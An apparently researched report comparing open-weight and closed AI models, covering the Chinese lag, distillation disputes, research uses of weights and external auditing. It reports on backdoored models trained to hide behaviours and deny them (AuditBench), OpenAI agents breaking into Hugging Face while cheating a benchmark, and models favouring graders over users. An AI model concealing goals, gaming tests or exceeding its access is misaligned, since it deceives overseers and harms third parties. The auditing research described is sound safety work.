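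The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts those rentals too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. One source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027.

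The November Arena leaderboard also suggests that chips matter more than release policy. Alibaba's best closed model is level with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, when it should be ahead if keeping a model closed made it better. Both trail the American leader by about 40 points. But computing power isn't enough by itself. xAI built one of the world's largest AI data centres, yet its best model ranks below K3.

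In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wonders why the gap isn't larger, given how much more the top three American developers can spend. He suggests that capability may rise only with the logarithm of computing power, so that each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying computing power by the same factor.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year the leaders' computing power grows fourfold and better methods make each unit three times as productive. Their effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a quarter of the computing power would be log 4 / log 12 of a year behind, or 6.7 months. With a tenth, it would be about 11 months behind. The lag would stay constant as long as the ratio did, so a large difference in resources can produce a modest, stable gap.

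Selling access to closed models helps pay for this computing power. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. But a developer can find the money elsewhere. Google and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising, had the first- and third-placed models on Arena in November.

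The value of user data is harder to assess. A closed provider sees what people ask and where its model fails, whereas people who run a downloaded model send nothing back to its developer. Lambert counts user data among the American companies' advantages but thinks these advantages have given them only small leads. OpenAI's position supports his view, since its best model was level with K3 on Arena in mid-November even though the company runs ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot.

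### Meta's change of policy

A developer that reaches the frontier has more to lose by publishing its weights, because rivals can then sell the same model. If leading developers stop publishing for this reason, the best open-weight model will usually come from a company that is behind. Closed models would then lead even if publishing had no effect on quality.

Meta once seemed to be an exception. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1. He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed versions of Unix, and argued that openness would benefit Meta. The company did not want to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. Outside developers would improve Llama and build tools for it. Because Meta did not sell access to models, giving one away would not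 undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He expected Llama to be the industry's most advanced model from the following year.

Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and the customised version on Arena damaged Meta's credibility. Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta's reorganised AI group released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. In August Meta released the smaller Muse Glimmer with open weights.

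Meta's decision greatly widened the measured gap. Its best closed model had 1,511 points on Arena in November, 15 behind the leader. If Meta had published that model's weights, the closed lead would have been 15 points instead of 39, and the leader's expected win rate against the best open-weight model would have been 52% instead of 56%.

It is less clear why Meta changed course. Its first strong model after Llama 4 was closed from the start, which fits the idea that developers stop publishing when they have something valuable to protect. But Zuckerberg cited safety in 2025, and Meta had also spent heavily on rebuilding its AI group, so it had a reason to seek new revenue. Meta has not turned against open weights in general, since it signed the July 2026 letter supporting them. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) describes the letter as an appeal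 to maintain American competitiveness.

### Alibaba and Z.ai

Some reports say the leading Chinese developers are also closing their flagship models, which is partly true of Alibaba. Since early 2025, it has sold some of its largest models, the Qwen Max line, only through its own services, while publishing smaller ones. In July 2026, three days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, and promised to publish them, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Whether or not it did, Alibaba's best model on Arena in November was still closed, and its best open-weight model was 43 points behind.

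The evidence that Z.ai is keeping its flagship models closed is much weaker. It published the weights of GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and none of the 12 closed Chinese models in Arena's top 100 in November was from Z.ai. Its short publication delay and new licence condition for GLM-5.3 don't amount to keeping a flagship closed.

Moonshot is the clearest evidence that success doesn't always make developers close their models. It published K3's weights, under a restricted licence, even though it had reason to think the model was close to the frontier.

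### How open-weight developers keep up

Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap as a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length, in September 2024 without explaining the training in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 with a paper describing its method, which other developers could use. Lambert thinks Chinese developers learn from one another especially quickly because they build openly on each other's work and have close ties to universities.

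Training also gets cheaper. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. By that rule, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, needed about a fifth as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15 trillion. Qwen2.5-72B came out two months later and, according to Cloutier and colleagues, performed close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Closed developers can use cheaper methods too, so falling costs don't necessarily narrow the gap, but they let more companies afford to stay near the frontier.

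Followers also have wealthy backers. Alibaba invests in Moonshot even though the two compete. The Chinese government supports the wider industry. In January 2026, eight of its agencies published a package that encouraged model training, fine-tuning and distillation for manufacturing. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found no government instruction to distil American models.

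### When distillation breaks the rules

Even a small set of answers from a stronger model can be useful for distillation. According to the Reuters review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and further trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples.

Many developers distill models with permission. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight models, and OpenAI, which has offered customers tools for distilling its models. Ai2 used distillation for the fully open Olmo 3.

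The dispute over distillation is about permission and means of access. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. A developer that uses false accounts to get around these limits breaches the provider's terms but hasn't necessarily broken the law. Reuters notes that distillation itself is legal, and Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

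The most detailed early allegation of distillation came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
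| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that avoid censored topics |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, payment methods and other account data, and had matched some Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

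Anthropic has since made larger claims. In June it accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September it had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to ThePrint, and 23 million to Moonshot, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

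The September report also accused Moonshot of sending its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days and said Moonshot used the answers for training. Moonshot declined to comment for Bloomberg's story, which NDTV Profit published as *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry rejected the wider US allegations on 9 September, calling distillation a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

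Anthropic has an interest in the allegations because it competes with these developers and supports chip controls. If Chinese progress depends on copying Claude, a narrow gap is not evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic's interests don't make the allegations false, but they are a reason to want evidence from others.

### How much did distillation contribute to Kimi K3?

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. CyberScoop notes that he did not explain how the government got this information. That month, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper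 that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

Some researchers pointed to the lack of public evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Others doubted the timing because Fable had come out only about five weeks before K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Five weeks is too short for Fable to have shaped much of K3's pretraining, but Fable could have supplied material for the last part of post-training. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models.

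OpenAI separately accused people associated with Moonshot of using specially designed prompts to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the campaign began on 1 July and reached up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot announced K3. Most of that activity came too late to help K3, though it could help a later model.

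Judging by its behavior, K3 has probably trained on some of Claude's writing. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 has introduced itself to users as Claude and that a separate test by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave similar evidence. But the paper's own experiment found that K3 did not adopt Claude's style, even when told it was Claude. The evidence doesn't show how much of Claude's writing K3 trained on, or whether Moonshot collected it through false accounts, because many of Claude's answers are on the public web.

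The alleged amount of data also suggests that distillation played a limited role. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would yield 46 billion tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on almost 400 times as many. Claude's answers could therefore be a large part of K3's post-training data but only a tiny part of the pretraining data a model of its size needs. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi similarly thinks that distillation from Claude clearly helped but was nowhere near the whole explanation. He notes that K3's preliminary ECI score was on the existing trend for Chinese models.

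The best evidence that distillation matters comes from people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot, who told Reuters that American companies' better safeguards against it had slowed both developers. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, was late partly for this reason, and Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The sources are unnamed, and if the lag grows in 2027, it may be impossible to tell whether the safeguards or the new chip rule caused it.

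### Does being a few months behind still matter?

Lambert argues that open models are in perpetual catch-up, even though he helps develop one, Olmo, at Ai2. Open-weight models keep gaining abilities that closed ones already had, but by then the closed ones can do something more valuable. In February 2026 Lambert thought the lag was steady at about six months and would most likely remain between six and nine months.

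Lambert suspects that distillation explains much of this. A developer can't copy answers from a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer that relies on distillation will stay close but behind. He expects distillation to matter less as post-training relies more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. But distillation may help there too, since Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for that kind of training. Lambert thinks open models could lead only if training costs fell by something like a hundredfold or developers found a way to combine separately trained models.

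Cloutier and colleagues compared open models with the first closed model of each of three periods, and concluded that the time needed to catch up had halved from one period to the next. Catching up took 8.5 months for reasoning models. In the most recent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, while GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. However, three periods are a small sample, and six months is only 29% less than 8.5.

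Their stronger point is that few companies used DeepSeek's R1 for anything valuable, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Once a model can do a job reliably, a customer may care more about price than about whether a newer model scores higher. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

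That comparison uses different dates and counts tokens rather than revenue, so it doesn't show that customers are leaving closed models. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although K3 scores higher on their tests. Lambert accepts that open models greatly reduce the cost of tasks they can already do. The two sides disagree mostly about how much future spending will go to tasks that only the newest models can handle. Anthropic grew while the gap was narrow, which suggests that this share is still large.

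### How companies earn money from free weights

Companies that publish weights usually sell something else that becomes more valuable when more people use the model. Nvidia sells chips to those who run the models, and cloud companies such as Alibaba rent out computers to run them on. Meta hoped outside improvements to Llama would make its own apps better, and Mistral charges businesses for help running models on their own systems. Google and OpenAI can attract developers with smaller open-weight models while charging for their best closed ones.

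Moonshot and Z.ai have a harder problem because they sell access to the models they give away. Suppose it costs $1 to generate a million tokens, and the developer must charge $2 to recover its training costs. A rival host that downloads the weights has no training costs to recover, so it could profit at $1.20. Free weights bring the developer publicity and users, but the most successful models also attract the most competition from hosts.

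The licences for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 address this problem by setting conditions for resellers. Moonshot's much lower revenue threshold covers more of the hosting market, so the company can ask for a share of hosting revenue while still releasing the weights.

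## What can researchers do with downloadable weights that an API does not allow?

Researchers who download a model can examine its calculations, retrain it and run the same version for as long as they keep a copy. An ordinary API only lets them send text and read the answers. That is enough to show that a model can do something, but seldom enough to find out why or to check the result years later. The main drawback is that downloadable models trail the best closed ones, so findings from them may not apply to those closed models.

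Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, sorted research goals by the access they require. The table below builds on their list.

| Research task | Ordinary API | Weights | Weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do a task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read or alter its activations | No | Yes | Yes |
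| Retrain it and share the result | No | Yes, if the licence allows | Yes |
| Rerun the same version years later | Only if the provider still offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to the training data | No | No | Possible |

### Planting flaws to test detection methods

Safety researchers want to know whether they could find a harmful tendency that a model conceals. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's flaws, so a search that finds nothing proves little. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and test whether an investigator who doesn't know about it can find it.

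In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

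An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

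Researchers could plant a flaw in a closed model through a provider's paid fine-tuning service, but they could not give the flawed model to anyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their flawed models, so other groups can try new methods on the same ones.

Fine-tuning can also help find flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited number of weights on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

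### Reading and altering activations

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while answering. Some tools translate these numbers into words or concepts. Others change the numbers, for example to push the model towards honesty, and researchers can then see how the answer changes.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five such tools. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering towards honesty cut the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

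That result is disappointing for tools that are among the main scientific reasons for wanting weights. However, the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence a tool had given it, so a human expert might do better. The three most successful tools did not read activations, but they still required more than ordinary chat access. They depended on controlling the exact text the model received, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, which a chat service normally adds itself.

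Researchers have also looked for hidden behaviours that nobody planted for a test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a censorship-like signal in some released models, including Chinese ones. Auditors would face this kind of problem in practice, but these behaviours are harder to confirm than planted ones because there is no known answer to check against.

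### Following a model through its training

AuditBench also shows that the training method affects what an auditor can find. Models that learned a behaviour from documents confessed to it more readily than models that learned it from example conversations. The best tool exposed 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models that had the weaker training against confession. Researchers can run this kind of experiment on any suitable downloaded model because they do the additional training themselves.

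To study the developer's own training, researchers need copies of the model from different stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which studies how models adapt to the user's variety of language, uses several versions of Ai2's Olmo. For Olmo 3 7B, these are the base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and the finished model. Giving each version the same prompts can show at which stage a habit appeared. The study's researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of every download so that others could obtain identical files.

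### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Closed providers retire models on a commercial schedule and may retire a model while scientific results that depend on it are still useful. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to early 2026 for the names of language models. They counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models. Commercial models with an API accounted for 77.7% of these uses, and open-weight models for 12.2%.

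In 41.6% of uses, the provider had retired the model before publication or planned to do so within two years. These cases all involve commercial models, because open-weight models have no retirement date. Among uses of commercial models with an API, the share is about 54%. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after that.

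*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that tested eight model variants through a hosting provider. On 15 July 2026, a month after the measurements, the provider withdrew four of the variants, so nobody can rerun the study as specified.

One of the four was Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had come second in their ranking. Google has published its weights, so a reviewer could download the model and repeat that part of the study, although the researchers write that neither they nor a reviewer can query it. The results might differ a little, since compression, hardware and software can all affect a model's answers.

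Changes are harder to notice when a model keeps its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% in recognising prime numbers. If a paper gave only the model's name, readers would not know which version produced its result. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison.

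A hosted service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other software to a model. If the service's answers change, researchers can't tell whether the provider changed the model or one of these additions. With the weights, they can run the model on its own.

Retiring an API model can interrupt research under way. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier study, and Anthropic deprecated one of that study's models during the work. The runs on that model had to be finished before the cut-off date.

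However, open weights would not fix most failed replications. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 69 papers that used OpenAI's services. The researchers reproduced only two, both partially. Most of the obstacles were ordinary problems, such as faulty code and incomplete documentation.

### Do auditors need more than an API?

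Safety auditors have similar problems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documents and results of internal tests. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which audits models and so has an interest in deeper access.

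The main argument for white-box access is that nobody can try every possible prompt. A black-box auditor who finds no failure has shown only that the chosen prompts did not cause one. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

White-box access may even provide evidence that a model lacks a particular tendency. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If an auditor tried and failed to tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of conversations in which the model happened to behave well.

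*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the strengths of black-box tests, which examine the system as it would behave in practice and carry less risk of leaks. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. The AuditBench results give some support to this emphasis on black-box tests, since the best tools worked through the model's inputs and outputs.

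Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors access, which doesn't require publishing the weights. They suggest auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers or work at its offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Supporters of open weights therefore need a further argument, for example that the developer should not choose who examines its model.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside auditors' access was often limited to an API and depended on the developer's discretion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to clarify the term, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.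 It also notes that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What full openness adds and costs

Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace a model's behavior to particular documents. To test their explanation, they have to retrain the model without those documents, which also takes the training code and enough computing power.

Ai2 publishes Olmo for this kind of research. *OLMo* (2024) contrasts its release with most earlier ones, which included only weights and the code for running the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists training and evaluation code, datasets, checkpoints and logs among the materials Ai2 released for the next generation.

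Ai2's best entry on the Arena board of 18 November 2026 ranked 251st with 1329±6 points. It is almost certainly an Olmo model, because it has an Apache 2.0 licence and Ai2's other main line, Tülu, builds on Meta's Llama. It trailed the closed leader by 197 points and Kimi K3 by 158. By the win-rate formula, the leader would get about 76% of the votes against it, and K3 about 71%.

Size probably explains more of this gap than openness does, since Kimi K3 is far larger than any Olmo model. In Ai2's own tests, reported in *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-weight base model came within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code. Ai2's best Arena entry was only 23 points behind OpenAI's best open-weight model and 41 points ahead of the original GPT-4. Full openness may still lower performance somewhat, because Ai2 has to train on data that it can publish.

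### Do findings carry over to stronger closed models?

The best open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months on most benchmarks, but researchers often study much weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in AuditBench, scored 1,318 on the November Arena leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6, which led Arena when the AuditBench paper came out in February, scored 1,503. That difference implies an expected win rate of 74% for Claude against Llama.

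Studying Kimi K3 would reduce the difference, but few university groups can afford the hardware. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter in favour of open weights that Microsoft hosts, asks policymakers to give researchers more access to computing power. It also claims that open weights let a broad community find and fix vulnerabilities. Nvidia and several companies that rent out computers signed the letter, and they would profit if more people ran downloaded models.

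Casper and colleagues describe researchers who used an open model's weights to create prompts that made it misbehave, then found that the same prompts worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. The researchers needed only API access to test the prompts on the closed models. Both closed models date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that such attacks work on current ones.

The AuditBench results are a reason for caution about detection methods. Tools that helped on some models often made detection worse on others, even though all the models started as the same Llama model. If a tool's success depends so much on the last stage of training, its success rate on Llama is a poor guide to how well it would work on Claude. Michaelov and colleagues add that a model's internal state and performance can change abruptly and unpredictably during training.

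Other failures may appear only in the developer's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. Studying a different, downloaded model would have been even less likely to catch it.

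Methods developed on open-weight models probably carry over to closed models better than measurements do. If outsiders invent a technique for reading activations, a developer can try it on its own models, but it would have to measure again how often the technique succeeds. Outsiders can use an API to check whether a behaviour carries over, but they need the developer's help to check a claim about what happens inside the model.

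### Substitutes for open access

Fine-tuning APIs, such as the one OpenAI has offered for GPT-3.5, are one substitute for downloadable weights. Auditors can use one to test whether a few harmful examples undo a model's safety training, but they cannot read the model's activations or keep the retrained model if the provider withdraws it. Casper and colleagues think a more flexible API could run many white-box tools remotely. Its designers would have to prevent users from reconstructing the weights from the results.

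Developers also give selected organisations early access. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR could study systems more advanced than those available to the public, but the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose.

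Evaluators embedded within a developer can get deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Planned work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
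| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and tests its monitoring |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and correct training |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which embedded evaluators can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. An embedded evaluator could therefore learn more about how OpenAI trains its models than the public can about how Kimi K3 was trained.

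Critics doubt that this amounts to the access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

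Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in its own announcement.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, in which case Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. The explanation helps readers judge the report, but they still can't check the evidence OpenAI has withheld.

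Funding may also affect the evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding. Even if an embedded evaluator had independent funding, other researchers could not repeat its experiments without the same access.

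Closed developers could make replication easier by publishing a model's weights when they retire it. By then, open-weight models may be much stronger. The original GPT-4, which OpenAI scheduled for retirement in October 2026, was already far below Kimi K3 on Arena. Publishing its weights would let researchers repeat old experiments, but it would not help them study frontier models. It might also reveal design details that OpenAI wants to keep secret.

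Michaelov and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which a provider would let users choose an exact model version and guarantee access to it for a reasonable period. They knew of no provider that offered this with sufficient assurances.

### Safety research inside closed laboratories

Supporters of closed development can reply that the best-funded safety research on frontier models happens inside closed laboratories. Staff there have the newest models, the training data and the computing power to use them. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

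Some important findings depend on access to a model during training. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asks for. Outsiders with only the finished weights could not have followed that change.

The reply is weaker when outsiders need to check a developer's claims about its own models. The developer can choose which results to publish, and nobody else can repeat an experiment on a model it keeps private. Wealthy laboratories may also find problems sooner but be no more willing to disclose them.

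Researchers at closed laboratories also benefit from open weights. Ten of the eleven people who wrote the AuditBench paper were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the team built its test models by planting flaws in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic could have planted the same flaws in Claude for its own use, but sharing those models would have meant publishing Claude's weights.

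## What do users, rivals and countries gain from open weights?

Companies and governments hope open weights will let them pay less, choose among suppliers, and keep using a model whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. Open weights protect users from losing a model if those users also control the computers that run it. The savings are less certain, because some closed models now cost about as little as open-weight ones.

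### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Shepard notes that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot.

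The signatories of the text that Microsoft hosts argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save expensive frontier models for problems that need them. They expect competition among developers, chip makers and cloud companies to lower prices. They also say customers would control their own data and avoid being tied to one provider. They add that openness can make AI safer, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes.

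They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

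Many of the signatories have an obvious commercial interest. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that people who run downloaded models could become more important customers for Nvidia's chips as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend less on Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that can run such models. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

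OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they sell closed models and could benefit from a ban on open-weight rivals. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried more about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Signing also required little of either company, because the letter commits nobody to publishing weights and both already have weaker open-weight models. Their signatures are evidence that they oppose a ban, but not that they would publish their best models.

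Anthropic has more to lose from cheap open-weight rivals, but Amodei opposes banning them and, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, calls less capable open models "a public good". He would rather restrict chip exports and distillation, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and require stronger safety tests for all models.

### What similar models cost

Arena lists the median cost of a task for some models on its text leaderboard. The table compares models with similar ratings on 22 November.

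| Model | Weights | Rating | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Closed | 1,502 | $0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 1,498 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Closed | 1,494 | $0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | Closed | 1,493 | $0.01 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Open | 1,481 | $0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | Open | 1,476 | $0.01 |

Xiaomi's model costs roughly a sixth as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and Opus would win only 52% of the votes between them. A customer who switched from Opus would therefore save a lot of money with little loss of quality, at least on ordinary chat. But the customer could save about as much by switching to a closed model from Google or Meta. Fable 5.1 costs at least 30 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash, although both are closed and their ratings are only four points apart. Across these open and closed models,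 price depends more on the company than on whether the weights are public.

The costs are rounded to the nearest cent, which hides differences between the cheapest models. Xiaomi's model must cost less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Arena marks it as a model that no cheaper one beats. Competition from open-weight models may also have pushed Google and Meta to charge less, but a list of prices can't show whether it did.

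The saving can be much larger on longer jobs, where a model writes more text. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that a typical agent run with Claude Opus 5 costs about 100 times as much as one with DeepSeek. It gives about the same ratio for GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI.

### Revolut's 90% saving

The British digital bank Revolut has reported one of the largest savings from open weights. In April 2026 it began running Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as the default coding assistant for about 2,000 engineers, and it later switched to GLM-5.3. The model runs on 56 Nvidia B200 chips and costs about $0.30 per million tokens, according to Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*. David Abitbol, who runs Revolut's AI infrastructure, says this is a tenth of what the bank paid Anthropic and OpenAI.

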